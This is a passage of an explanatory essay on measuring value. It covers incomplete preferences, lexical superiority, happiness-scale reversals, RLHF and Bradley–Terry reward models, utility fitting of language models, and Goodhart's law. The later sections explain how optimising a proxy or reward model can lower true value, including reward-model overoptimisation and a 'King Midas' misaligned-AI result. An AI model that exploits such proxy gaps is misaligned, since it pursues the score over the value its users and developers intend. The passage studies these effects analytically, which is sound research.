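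*There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that money pumps rely on the assumption, probably false, that only the options still open can bear on what it is rational to choose. Nadia could instead refuse anything worse than an option she has already turned down. In the first scheme, she may swap her job for the clarinet, but then she refuses the job at £60,000. In the second, she can end up with the clarinet on full pay or with her original job, but if she has refused £60,000, she won't take £59,500.

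Other philosophers reach similar conclusions for different reasons. Broome says that in choosing the clarinet over the better-paid law job, Nadia has already chosen it over worse law jobs too. She may later change her mind and take one of those, but it would be puzzling for her to endorse both decisions at once. Chang thinks that when two options are on a par, committing to one gives us a new reason to stay with it.

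Gustafsson answers that once Nadia has turned down the job, only her preferences between the remaining options should guide her, and that having made a plan is not in itself a reason to keep to it. If her plan makes her prefer the clarinet, he says, she has avoided the loss only by giving up the preferences he was criticising.

This answer doesn't seem to refute the rule. Worrying about sunk costs is a mistake when it leads someone to choose an option she thinks is worse, and Nadia's rule never does that. Her preferences don't settle the second choice, so she needs some other way to make it, and remembering what she has turned down works better than tossing a coin. Money pumps therefore show that people with incomplete preferences need to keep track of their earlier choices, but not that they must make their preferences complete.

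The argument is also about preferences, not value. If Gustafsson were right, Nadia would have to rank the two careers, but she could do so more or less arbitrarily. It wouldn't follow that the career she ranked higher was better.

### Taking the sugar

Incomplete preferences cause a different problem when there is risk. The philosopher Caspar Hare described it in *Take the sugar* (2010), where the "sugar" is a small bonus that doesn't settle a hard choice. Suppose someone has tossed a coin and put job offers in two envelopes according to how it landed, and Nadia doesn't know the result.

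| | First envelope | Second envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Law with the rise | Clarinet |
| Tails | Clarinet with the rise | Law |

Each envelope gives her an even chance of law or the clarinet, but the first always includes the rise, so it seems the obvious choice. However, if the coin landed heads, she does not prefer law with the rise to the clarinet, and if it landed tails, she does not prefer the clarinet with the rise to law. So she knows that she would not prefer the first envelope once she learned the result.

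Hare argues that she should take the sugar, and the first envelope does have the higher expected utility on both u and v. On u, it gives her 3 more than the second if the coin landed heads (8 against 5) and 1 less if it landed tails (6 against 7). On v, it gives her 1 less with heads and 3 more with tails. Either way, taking it gives her an even chance of gaining 3 or losing 1.

The argument for having no preference treats each gap as if it were a tie. If both comparisons were ties, Nadia would have no reason to prefer either envelope. But her comparison of law with the clarinet is unsettled, and it counts for the first envelope in one case and against it in the other, so it cancels out. Philosophers still disagree about the puzzle. Doody develops his own impossibility result in *Hard Choices Made Harder*: no decision theory that allows preferences with such gaps can satisfy all of a handful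 of individually plausible constraints.

### Lexical superiority

Some goods are easy to compare but hard to put on a single scale. Many people believe that sparing one person a year of agony is better than sparing any number of people a mild headache. This is a case of lexical superiority, in which some amount of one good outweighs any amount of another. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value superiority*, call this weak superiority. They call it strong superiority when any amount of the first good, however small, outweighs any amount of the second.

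Neither relation rules out a utility function. The Olympic medal table has one, in which any number of silvers adds less than one gold. In the same way, the value of sparing people headaches might approach a limit below the value of sparing one person the agony. We could then reasonably choose to spare a million people a headache for certain rather than take a tiny chance of preventing the agony.

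On a stricter view, any chance of preventing the agony matters more than preventing any number of headaches. This violates continuity, because no chance of preventing the agony is exactly as good as preventing one headache for certain. Any chance above zero is better, and a chance of zero is worse.

The other axioms can still hold without continuity, and Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that they then lead to vectors of utilities instead of single numbers. Here each prospect gets a pair of numbers: the expected number of people spared agony, then the expected number spared a headache. The second number matters only if the first numbers are equal. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing one case of agony gets (0.000001, 0). Preventing a billion headaches for certain gets (0, 1,000,000,000), so it is worse.

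This is difficult to accept, because almost everything we do slightly changes somebody's chance of agony, so headaches would hardly ever affect what we ought to do. Gustafsson objects that someone with a ranking like this would pay a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small chance of the better outcome, which seems fanatical. He concedes that this is not quite a money pump, and that an infinite difference between the outcomes might justify the payment.

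### The sequence argument

A second objection applies to both versions. We can list pains from agony down to a mild headache, each only slightly milder than the one before. For each pain, sparing enough people the next one down seems at least as good as sparing one person the pain itself. If we repeat this step down the list, we conclude that sparing enough people a mild headache is at least as good as sparing one person the agony.

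The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* replies that the last step doesn't follow, relying on a result by Arrhenius and Rabinowicz. An example with three pains shows how the reasoning can fail. The numbers in it are the value of sparing different numbers of people from pain.

| People spared | Severe pain | Moderate pain | Mild pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 1 |
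| 2 | 4 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 2.8 | 1.75 |
| More and more | No limit | No limit | Approaches 2 |

Sparing two people the moderate pain is better than sparing one person the severe pain, and sparing two people the mild pain is better than sparing one person the moderate pain. Yet sparing one person the severe pain is better than sparing any number of people the mild pain. Preventing the severe pain is therefore strongly superior to preventing the mild one, though there is no strong superiority between severe and moderate or between moderate and mild. This is possible because it takes two moderate pains to outweigh the severe one, and no number of mild pains outweighs two moderate ones.

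But that is a case of weak superiority between neighbours, and the series must contain at least one such case if the ordering is complete and transitive. Otherwise, enough of each good would match any amount of the one before it, and so enough of the last good would match any amount of the first. *Millian Superiorities*, an earlier paper by Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, concludes that the series must contain an abrupt break, though a less drastic one than critics had suggested.

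The example also gives each further case of mild pain less weight than the last. Many people will reject this, because sparing someone a headache doesn't seem to matter less when we have already spared others. Suppose instead that adding the same good to two options never changes how they rank, a condition that Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call independence. If sparing one person some pain is no better than sparing 100 people a slightly milder one, we can replace each of two people with 100, so sparing two people the first pain is no better than sparing 200 the second. The same reasoning works for any other number. So if sparing some number of people the first pain is better than sparing any number the second, sparing just one person the first must be too, and weak superiority turns into strong superiority. Somewhere in the series, then, sparing one person a pain must be better than sparing a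 billion people a pain that is hardly any milder.

The vector views have a similar problem when applied to whole lives. According to *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views*, they preserve transitivity and separability, but if lives can differ by small enough steps, the views imply that for some good life, any number of lives at that level is not worse than any number of slightly worse lives.

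One reply is that "better" is vague, so the break has no exact location and it is less surprising that nobody can point to it. Another is to give up completeness. Derek Parfit used this reply against a similar argument about populations, which starts with ten billion excellent lives and ends by favouring an enormous number of lives barely worth living. If at some step the larger population is neither better nor worse than the smaller one, nor exactly as good, the argument stops there.

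But this works only if the two populations remain incomparable no matter how much larger the second becomes. Nadia's careers are not like that, because a high enough salary would make law better. Chang admits that such persistent parity is generally implausible, although she thinks it might exist in series like these. Someone who already believes in lexical superiority may find persistent parity easier to accept than a sharp break, but the small-improvement argument does not support it.

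## Do choices and ratings reveal how much better one thing is?

Researchers who want to know what people value usually ask them to rate something, such as their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, or to choose between two things, and then treat the answers as amounts. They seldom ask people to rank lotteries or compare improvements.

### Happiness surveys

The General Social Survey, a long-running American study, asks people whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. Economists often score the answers 3, 2 and 1 and compare groups by their average scores. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, showed that a different assumption about the scale can reverse almost any such comparison.

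Part of the problem is that an average depends on the size of the gaps between the answers, as with the library inspector's grades, where squaring gave the other branch the higher average. But each answer also covers a range of happiness, and that can matter even when the gaps don't. In the American experiment Moving to Opportunity, some families in public housing received a rent voucher they could use only in a neighbourhood with little poverty. Years later, researchers compared families who had used the voucher with similar families who had not been offered one.

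| | No voucher | Moved with a voucher |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 24.2% | 26.2% |
| Pretty happy | 47.0% | 56.4% |
| Not too happy | 28.8% | 17.4% |

The movers gave the top answer more often and the bottom answer less often, so they have the higher average however we score the three answers, as long as we keep them in order. To reverse the result, we have to consider how happiness varies among people who gave the same answer. Suppose each group's underlying happiness, h, follows a bell curve, with the boundaries between the answers at 0 and 1. The movers then have a mean of 0.60, against 0.44 for the others. But the others are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.79 against 0.63, so a larger share of them have very high values of h.

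Now measure happiness by e^(ch), with c above 0. This keeps everybody in the same order but stretches the top of the scale. If h has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the new mean is

e^(cμ + c²σ²/2)

so a group gains from being more spread out. The two groups tie when c is 1.33, and for any higher c the families without vouchers are happier on average. At the tie, happiness is still less skewed than American incomes are. The survey answers fit h and e^(ch) equally well.

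In an online appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) tested nine well-known findings and could reverse all of them, some more easily than others. In British data, married men are happier on average than men who have never married, but a mild stretch of the scale (c = 0.32) reverses this. To reverse the same finding for women, they had to stretch the bottom of the scale so far that about 99.9% of married women were happier than the average for married women. In a survey of 59 countries, Nigeria comes fifth if happiness follows a bell curve in each country. It comes first if happiness is as skewed towards the top as American wealth is, and last if it is equally skewed towards the bottom. Iraq is in the bottom ten in all three cases.

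The sizes of effects can change too. On the bell-curve assumption, a one-percentage-point rise in European unemployment lowers average life satisfaction as much as a 1.73-point rise in inflation. With a slight stretch (c = 0.375), a one-point rise in unemployment does as much harm as a one-point rise in inflation.

### Do people space their answers evenly?

These examples show which scales are compatible with the answers, but some of those scales may be much more plausible than others. Kaiser and Vendrik (2021), in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research*, replied that reversals occur only if people use the answers in a strongly non-linear way, and argued that people use them almost linearly.

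One kind of evidence is what people do after rating their satisfaction. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used about 700,000 observations from surveys that followed people in Britain, Germany and Australia for decades. They compared people's satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health with whether they moved house, separated, changed jobs or went into hospital in the following year. In 9 of 12 comparisons, the satisfaction rating predicted the event better than economic and social facts that included income, education and marital status. The margins were often tiny, but for British job changes the rating explained 4.4% of the variation, compared with 2.0% for the facts.

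The chance of leaving also fell in a nearly straight line as satisfaction rose. According to Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive*, people who rated their job 6 out of 7 had a 10% chance of quitting.

This is strong evidence that the ratings carry information, but weaker evidence that equal steps in a rating correspond to equal steps in satisfaction. The graph relates the rating to the chance of leaving, and neither is satisfaction. If people reported the square root of their satisfaction, and their chance of leaving also fell in proportion to that square root, the line would be just as straight. Loftus made the same point about recall and the strength of a memory.

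In an online survey for *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain to rate their lives from 0 to 10, then drag sliders along a line to show how far apart they had taken the answers to be. Kaiser and Lepinteur scored each person's spacing from 0, if all the gaps were equal, to 1, if a single gap took up the whole line. Among the 883 people who passed the checks, the average was about 0.17 after corrections for careless answers. Around 36% said they had meant the gaps to be equal.

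Other methods gave averages between about 0.12 and 0.24. One of them asked people to rate how tall they were from 0 to 10 and then to give their actual height, which has a real scale.

Kaiser and Lepinteur then reproduced 28,522 coefficients from 73 economics papers on well-being. Each coefficient estimates how a factor such as unemployment is related to reported well-being. For each result, they looked for the smallest departure from equal spacing that would overturn it. The last column of the table is limited to rescalings about as uneven as the average person's, with scores up to 0.15 or 0.20.

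| | Any rescaling that keeps the order | Plausible rescalings |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients whose sign can flip | About 60% | About 25% |
| Significant main results that can lose significance | 24% | 15% |
| Average effect of unemployment, as a multiple of the effect of log income | −1 to −10 | −2 to −5 |

The 25% figure makes the papers look less reliable than they are. Four-fifths of the coefficients belong to background variables that the papers did not print. Plausible rescalings almost never changed the sign of a main result that was significant at the 5% level.

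Plausible rescalings changed the sizes of the effects much more than their direction. In data on 1.2 million Americans, assuming equal spacing between the survey answers implies that someone on the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 more a year to make up for being unemployed. Plausible rescalings put the figure between $186,000 and $312,000. So these surveys are good evidence that unemployment makes people less satisfied, but they don't reliably show how much money would compensate them.

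Kaiser and Lepinteur also found that a continuous scale gave nearly the same coefficients as whole-number answers, which suggests that differences within a single answer, like those in the voucher example, matter little in practice. Comparing groups still requires people to use the scale in the same way, and Bond and Lang rejected that assumption whenever they could test it.

A sceptic about cardinal value could object to the sliders as well. People use them to judge the distance between two levels of satisfaction, and Samuelson saw no reason to expect such judgements to add up. If someone already thinks these distances exist, the test can help them find out whether the answers track them, but it can't show that the distances exist.

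### From choices to rewards

AI developers also need to know how much better one output is than another, and they usually infer this from choices. To make a language model's answers more helpful, developers often show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, and train the language model to produce answers that score highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

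Each choice says only which answer is better, but the reward model has to say by how much. The usual link between them is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who described it in 1952. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), it assumes that

P(A is chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If we know the probability P that people choose A, we can rearrange this formula to find the difference in reward, which is ln(P / (1 − P)).

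| How often people choose A over B | Difference in reward |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 73% | 1 |
| 88% | 2 |
| 99% | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 |

The formula measures the strength of a preference by how consistently people express it. If people choose A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, the formula gives a difference in reward of 1 for each pair. These add up to 2, so it predicts that people will choose A over C 88% of the time. If the formula is true, choices determine the rewards except for the zero point, which is arbitrary.

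But the amounts depend on the formula. The psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a similar model in the 1920s, with a bell curve in place of the Bradley–Terry curve. A 99% preference is 2.3 times as strong as an 88% one in the table, but only twice as strong in the simplest version of Thurstone's model.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give a more basic objection. Suppose the answers in one pair differ only in an obvious spelling mistake, while in another pair one answer gives accurate medical advice and the other gives dangerously wrong advice. People will pick the better answer nearly every time in both cases, so the formula assigns the two improvements about the same size. Choices between nothing and $5 or $5,000 raised the same difficulty. How often people agree depends partly on how easy it is to see which answer is better.

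Developers usually don't know how often people would make the same choice again, either. Their data typically contain only one choice for each pair of answers, so the reward model has to estimate this frequency from other pairs.

### Why an order is not enough

Whitfill and Slocum also use a small example to prove that no training method can always find the best model if its only data are rankings of answers.

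1. A developer can release one of two models. They differ on only two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question, and Model 2 gives the better-spelled answer to a request for a recipe.
2. One possible developer cares more about the medical question and prefers Model 1. Another cares more about the recipe and prefers Model 2.
3. Both developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt, so they would supply identical data.
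4. Any method that uses only these data must choose the same model for both, and it will be the wrong one for one of them.

More data of the same kind wouldn't help, since the two developers would agree on every label.

The proof assumes that the labels are noiseless. If people sometimes chose the worse answer, exactly as often as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, enough repeated choices would reveal how much better one answer is than another. So the case against current training methods depends on the spelling example as well as the theorem.

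The rankings lack a common unit for different prompts. Whitfill and Slocum show that if the developer's ranking of models satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, each model's value is a sum of rewards, one for each prompt. We can multiply all the rewards by the same positive number, or add a different constant for each prompt, without changing the ranking. Adding rewards across prompts requires comparable units but not comparable levels, as does adding up gains and losses across people.

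### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum use money to measure how much better one answer is than another. They collected more than 25,000 pairs of answers and asked five labellers how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. In one pair with a high value, the question was about common data structures in computing, and the worse answer was just an error message. In a pair with a low value, both answers correctly explained what a nuclear family is, but one was more formal and informative. Stating a sum took the labellers roughly 6 to 10% longer than choosing between the answers.

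They compared training on these sums with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which relies on the Bradley–Terry formula but trains the language model on choices without a separate reward model. Their most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could also say which model they preferred overall. In 401 cases, the method using money favoured the labeller's preferred model 90.3% of the time and DPO did so 83.3% of the time. The two methods disagreed in only 48 of those cases. There, the method using money was right in 92% and DPO in 33%. (Some labellers were indifferent, so both methods could be right.)

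This is good evidence that the sums contain information the choices leave out. However, the same labellers priced the three improvements just before judging the models, which may have made them more inclined to judge the models by the total.

The results from ordinary training are less clear. Whitfill and Slocum trained Mistral-7B, a small language model by current standards, on the labelled pairs. It favoured the better answer in new pairs 51.6% of the time when trained with data on how much people would pay, and 51.1% without it. When they weighted the pairs by how much people would pay, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. On pairs that differed only in style, training without the payment data, using DPO, did better, at 66.7% against 55.6%. This fits the idea that payment data shifts training towards important improvements, but results from a model this small can't show how much a leading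 system would gain.

The payments were also hypothetical, and people often say they would pay more than they do when the money is real. Only the ratios between the sums matter, so it would make no difference if everyone overstated every sum by half. But the ratios will be wrong if people exaggerate more for alarming mistakes than for dull ones.

The method also assumes that utility is linear in money, so a $5 improvement is exactly five times as good as a $1 improvement. That is reasonable for sums too small to affect how someone lives, but less so for an answer that could injure someone, because a person may have too little money to express how much it matters. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's sums by their standard deviation, so a rich labeller doesn't count for more than a poor one. Much like relative utilitarianism, this sets the units by a rule and can't show who stands to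 gain or lose more.

### When users want different things

Whitfill and Slocum consider one developer's preferences over many prompts. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, instead keep the prompt fixed and consider many users who disagree. They ask how much average utility a training method can lose because it learns only from choices. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest possible average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 1 means that no average utility is lost, and a distortion of 4 means that users may get only a quarter of the average utility they could have had.

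In the model, each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each user chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in utility multiplied by β. The higher β is, the more reliably users choose the answer they prefer. If one answer's utility for a user is 0.1 higher than the other's, the user picks it 62% of the time when β is 5, and 99.3% of the time when β is 50.

It might seem that more reliable choices must make for better training. An example with two answers shows why they can make it worse.

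| | Utility for 60% of users | Utility for 40% of users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Answer B | 0.1 | 1 | 0.46 |

When β is 50, both groups nearly always choose the answer they prefer, so A wins about 60% of comparisons and training favours it. Users then get, on average, about a quarter of the utility B would have given them. When β is 5, the majority chooses inconsistently because its preference is weak, while the minority still chooses B almost every time, so A wins only 38% of comparisons and training favours B. The noise helps because how consistently each group chooses now depends on how strongly it feels.

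Gölz and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited comparisons in total, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2 if each user makes only one comparison. When β is 5, the exact bound is about 2.5, so any method will achieve at most about 40% of the best average utility for some population.

| | Training can change the model freely | Training must keep the model close to the original |
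|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least about β, and at most proportional to β² | Grows at least exponentially with β, and can be unlimited |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About β/2 | About β/2 |

The last column is closer to practice, because developers normally limit how far training can move a model, partly to avoid over-optimising the reward model. The distortion of RLHF can be unlimited if the way developers pair answers makes some combinations more likely than others.

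Nash learning from human feedback sets up a game between two players instead of assigning a reward to each answer. Each player chooses a mixture of answers, and its score is the margin by which users prefer its answers to the other player's. The method trains the model to use a mixture that no other permitted mixture can beat on average. It doesn't recover how strongly users prefer one answer to another, and with β at 50 it would also choose A in the example. But its distortion never exceeds about β/2, which is the best guarantee any method can give from one comparison per user.

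The bounds describe the worst possible population, so they don't show that RLHF usually does badly. They also assume that the Bradley–Terry formula holds for each user and that utilities can be compared between people. If users agree about spelling mistakes because the mistakes are easy to spot, the noise in their choices is a poorer guide to utility than the bounds assume.

### Fitting utilities to language models

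Some researchers have used the same methods to study what language models themselves prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of them to 23 models and asked which outcome each model would prefer. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders, then fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which every outcome has its own average utility, μ, and its own spread, σ:

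P(x is chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

The larger models had more consistent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

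*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) confirmed this consistency in seven newer models. It fitted utilities to their choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and topic.

These results are good evidence that each language model ranks the outcomes in a fairly stable order when researchers ask in this format. They are much weaker evidence that the fitted numbers measure how much better one outcome is for the model. A rule that gave the same answers every time would be perfectly predictable, and the sizes of the differences between its fitted numbers would come almost entirely from the assumptions of the statistical model. The spelling objection also applies here, because a language model may choose one outcome nearly every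 time whether it prefers that outcome slightly or enormously.

Averaging over both orders can also hide the fact that a model isn't responding to the outcomes at all. A model that always picks the first option will choose each outcome half the time and look indifferent between them. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) therefore treats label invariance as a condition for reading a model's choice probabilities as stable utilities. Label invariance means that an option's utility doesn't depend on whether the prompt calls it A or B.

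*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested whether the labels and order of the options affected how 30 models chose between short-term and long-term options. Most models nearly always made the same choice when the labels changed from a and b to x and y, at least for some time horizons. Swapping the order of the options had more effect, and the effect depended on the horizon. For Anthropic's Claude models, it was greatest at horizons of 20 to 50 years. A utility function fitted at one horizon may therefore describe the same model badly at another.

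A model can also answer questions about outcomes consistently without those answers affecting what it does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* followed its fitted rankings with behavioural experiments and reports a gap between the utilities and the models' behaviour, so an outcome that ranks highly when a researcher asks about it may not work as an incentive.

Prices don't remove the problem. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) studied systems in which a language model reads a description of someone's tastes and judges offers of items at set prices on that person's behalf. It assumed, as Whitfill and Slocum did, that an offer's utility is the item's utility minus its price, so raising both prices by £1 should never change which of two offers is better. The models' judgments were not consistent with any such set of utilities. Some of the inconsistency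 could be due to a false assumption about money, since a person might reasonably care more about each pound as prices rise. Either way, the judgments don't give the items fixed amounts of value.

Choices between lotteries, which von Neumann and Morgenstern used to build their cardinal scale, have a similar problem. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) gave seven models high-stakes decisions with the same facts and probabilities, described either as gains or as losses. All seven models' choices shifted with the wording by more than they varied when the researchers repeated the same question. The average shift was just as large when the researchers rewrote the questions as ordinary conversation. Someone who derived utilities from these choices would get different scales from the gain and loss descriptions, although the outcomes were the same.

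## Why can maximising a proxy lower the value it stands for?

A maximiser looks for the options with the highest proxy scores, and those are often the options where the proxy is most misleading. So a proxy that tracks true utility well in ordinary cases can still lead a maximiser to a bad choice.

The British economist Charles Goodhart described a version of this problem in 1975, in an article on monetary policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes his remark that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it to control something. Goodhart's law is best known in a later wording by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

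In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law:

- Regressional: the proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal, so the highest scores are partly due to error.
- Extremal: maximising leads to extreme options, where the relationship found in ordinary cases no longer holds.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal go together, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal.
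- Adversarial: somebody with other aims manipulates the proxy.

Choosing basketball players by height alone is an example of the first. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates the third with a language model's answers. Longer answers may be better on average because they contain more information, but padding an answer doesn't improve it. A library that shortens its loan periods to raise its loan count makes the same mistake.

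### Choosing the highest score

Suppose a foundation scores proposals for library projects, and each score is the project's true value plus an independent error. Values and errors both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Since value and error vary equally, a project's true value is, on average, half its score.

The scores have a standard deviation of √2, and the best of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The winning project therefore scores about 4.6 and is worth about 2.3. If the foundation could see true values, it would choose a project worth about 3.2.

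The winner is worth much less than its score suggests, but it is still the right project to choose because a higher score always means a higher expected value. Searching more projects also always helps, and with only 100 the winner would be worth about 1.8. So an imperfect correlation doesn't by itself cause proxy failure.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend this calculation to errors that are correlated with value. Let a be the variance of the values, b the variance of the errors and c their covariance. For a high threshold m, the expected value of a project that scores above m is about

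m(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

The denominator is the variance of the scores, so it is positive. If a + c is also positive, expected value keeps rising with the threshold. If a + c is negative, expected value falls, but then scores and values are negatively correlated among ordinary projects too, and the foundation would have had no reason to use the scores. So if values and errors jointly follow bell curves, raising the threshold can't first increase expected value and then reduce it.

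The correlation between score and value disappears among the top scorers. Their scores are so close together that most of the differences in their value are unrelated to the scores. The measure is no longer good in Strathern's sense, but raising the threshold still selects better projects. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case "benign".

### Heavy-tailed errors

Very large errors are extremely rare on a bell curve. Other distributions have heavier tails, meaning extreme values are more common. The table shows how this affects a comparison between a project worth 1 and a project worth 0. It lists how many times more likely the better project is to score above a given threshold.

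| Distribution of errors | Threshold of 3 | Threshold of 6 | Threshold of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 17 | 291 | About 108,000 |
| Exponential, where the chance of an error above x is e^−x | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law, where the chance of an error above x is 1/x² | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

When errors follow a bell curve, higher scores are increasingly strong evidence of value. With exponential errors, the evidence eventually stops getting stronger. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that, with exponential errors and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, expected value rises to a certain level as the score threshold increases, then stays there. With power-law errors, the evidence gets weaker at very high scores, because these almost always come from very large errors, which are as likely for bad projects as for good ones.

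Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result of this kind. If errors are independent of true utility and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected utility of options above the threshold approaches the average for all options as the threshold rises. If the errors have a light enough tail and true utility has no upper limit, expected utility instead grows without limit.

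Occasional typing errors can have a similar effect. Suppose that one proposal in 1,000 contains a mistake that adds a random amount between 0 and a million to its score, whatever its merits. The table gives the average true value of the winning project.

| Projects scored | Without typing errors | With typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

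Among 10,000 proposals there will be about ten mistakes, and the project with the largest mistake will be selected. This is proxy failure, because searching more proposals leads to a higher score but a worse project. A foundation that had tried the method on only 10 or 100 projects would have had little warning of this.

Even so, the foundation does no worse on average than if it had picked a project at random. As long as errors are independent of value, a better project has at least as good a chance of winning as a worse one. Selection by score can do worse than a random choice only if the errors depend on value. This could easily happen if applicants with poor projects are more likely to invent figures.

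Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which true value averages 1 and can't fall below 0, and the least valuable options have the largest errors. In one version, options that score above 20 are worth about 1/400 on average, and those above 100 are worth about 1/10,000. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a case in which value falls without limit, even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of value. The worst options have the heaviest tail of errors, so they get the most extreme scores.

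Maximising a proxy can lower value even when the two are highly correlated. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that if errors are heavy-tailed and the correlation between score and value is 0.9, selecting a smaller group than the top half can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. If errors instead follow a bell curve and the correlation is 0.99, their formula implies that scores remain a useful guide until we select about one option in 50 billion.

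It is hard to know which kind of error a real proxy has. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two small reward models gave to thousands of pieces of text. On text written by a language model, the scores roughly followed a bell curve, which suggests that the errors have light tails too. But Kwa and colleagues doubt that the errors are independent of true utility, which the favourable theorem requires.

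Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that strong optimisation pressure plausibly does harm by default, because it leads to better results only under narrow conditions. The theorems don't seem to support this, since the harmful results also need special conditions, such as very large errors concentrated among the worst options. Maier and colleagues are more convincing when they say that nobody can tell in advance at what point further optimisation starts to do harm, as the typing errors illustrate.

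All these results treat a score as true utility plus an error, which makes sense only if utility is measured on at least an interval scale. The figure of 2.3 depends on that scale. But when independent errors have heavy enough tails, part of the conclusion requires only a ranking of the options by utility. As the score threshold rises, the proportions of good, middling and bad options above it approach those among all the options.

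### What happens to the things a proxy omits

Maximising a proxy can lower the value it stands for even when the measurement is accurate. A library director could count loans perfectly and still ruin the library by taking money from everything else to increase them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, compare this problem to the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then couldn't eat. In their model, a list of features describes the state of the world. Each feature has a minimum value, and true utility increases with every feature. Increasing any feature uses more resources, and a state is feasible only if it uses no more than are available. The proxy depends on only some of the features.

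They prove that if maximising the proxy leads to a final state, every omitted feature is at its minimum there:

1. Suppose the proxy is as high as it can be, but some omitted feature is still above its minimum.
2. Lower that feature slightly. The proxy stays the same, because it doesn't depend on the feature, but the total cost falls.
3. Spend the savings on a feature that the proxy includes. Since cost changes continuously, the budget will cover some small increase.
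4. The proxy is now higher than before, which contradicts step 1.

The proof does not depend on true utility, so the result also covers proxies that are merely correlated with what matters. If the town cares only about how much people learn, but the director maximises loans, the director will cut spending on learning to its minimum.

However, the proof assumes that every omitted feature competes with the proxy for resources. If the staff can be friendly without using any of those resources, the director has no reason to make them less friendly.

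It may also be fine for an omitted feature to reach its minimum. Suppose a pound buys one unit of either of two goods, and the second is worth twice as much per unit. A director who counts only the second good will buy none of the first, which is the best way to spend the money.

In an example from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, only happiness, x, and beauty, y, matter, and true utility is x + y. Neither feature can fall below 0, and a state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20, so each further unit of either feature uses up twice as much of that limit as the one before. The best state has about 3.32 of each feature and a utility of about 6.64. If we can't measure beauty and maximise x alone, we end with no beauty and about 4.25 of happiness, so utility is also about 4.25.

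Suppose we start with 2 of each and give up beauty only when we have to.

| Happiness | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first the budget lets us increase happiness without losing any beauty. After that, each gain in happiness means giving up beauty that is worth more, and giving up the last unit of beauty adds only 0.08 to happiness. Maximising the proxy still leaves us slightly better off than when we started, though we would have done much better to stop when happiness reached 4. But if we had started with 3 of each, and so a utility of 6, we would have ended up worse off.

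### When is the result worse than the starting point?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for a condition that guarantees harm and chose compactness. It requires that, for any level of utility, the states within the budget that are at least that good form a compact set. A compact set contains its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. States count even if they fall below the minimums.

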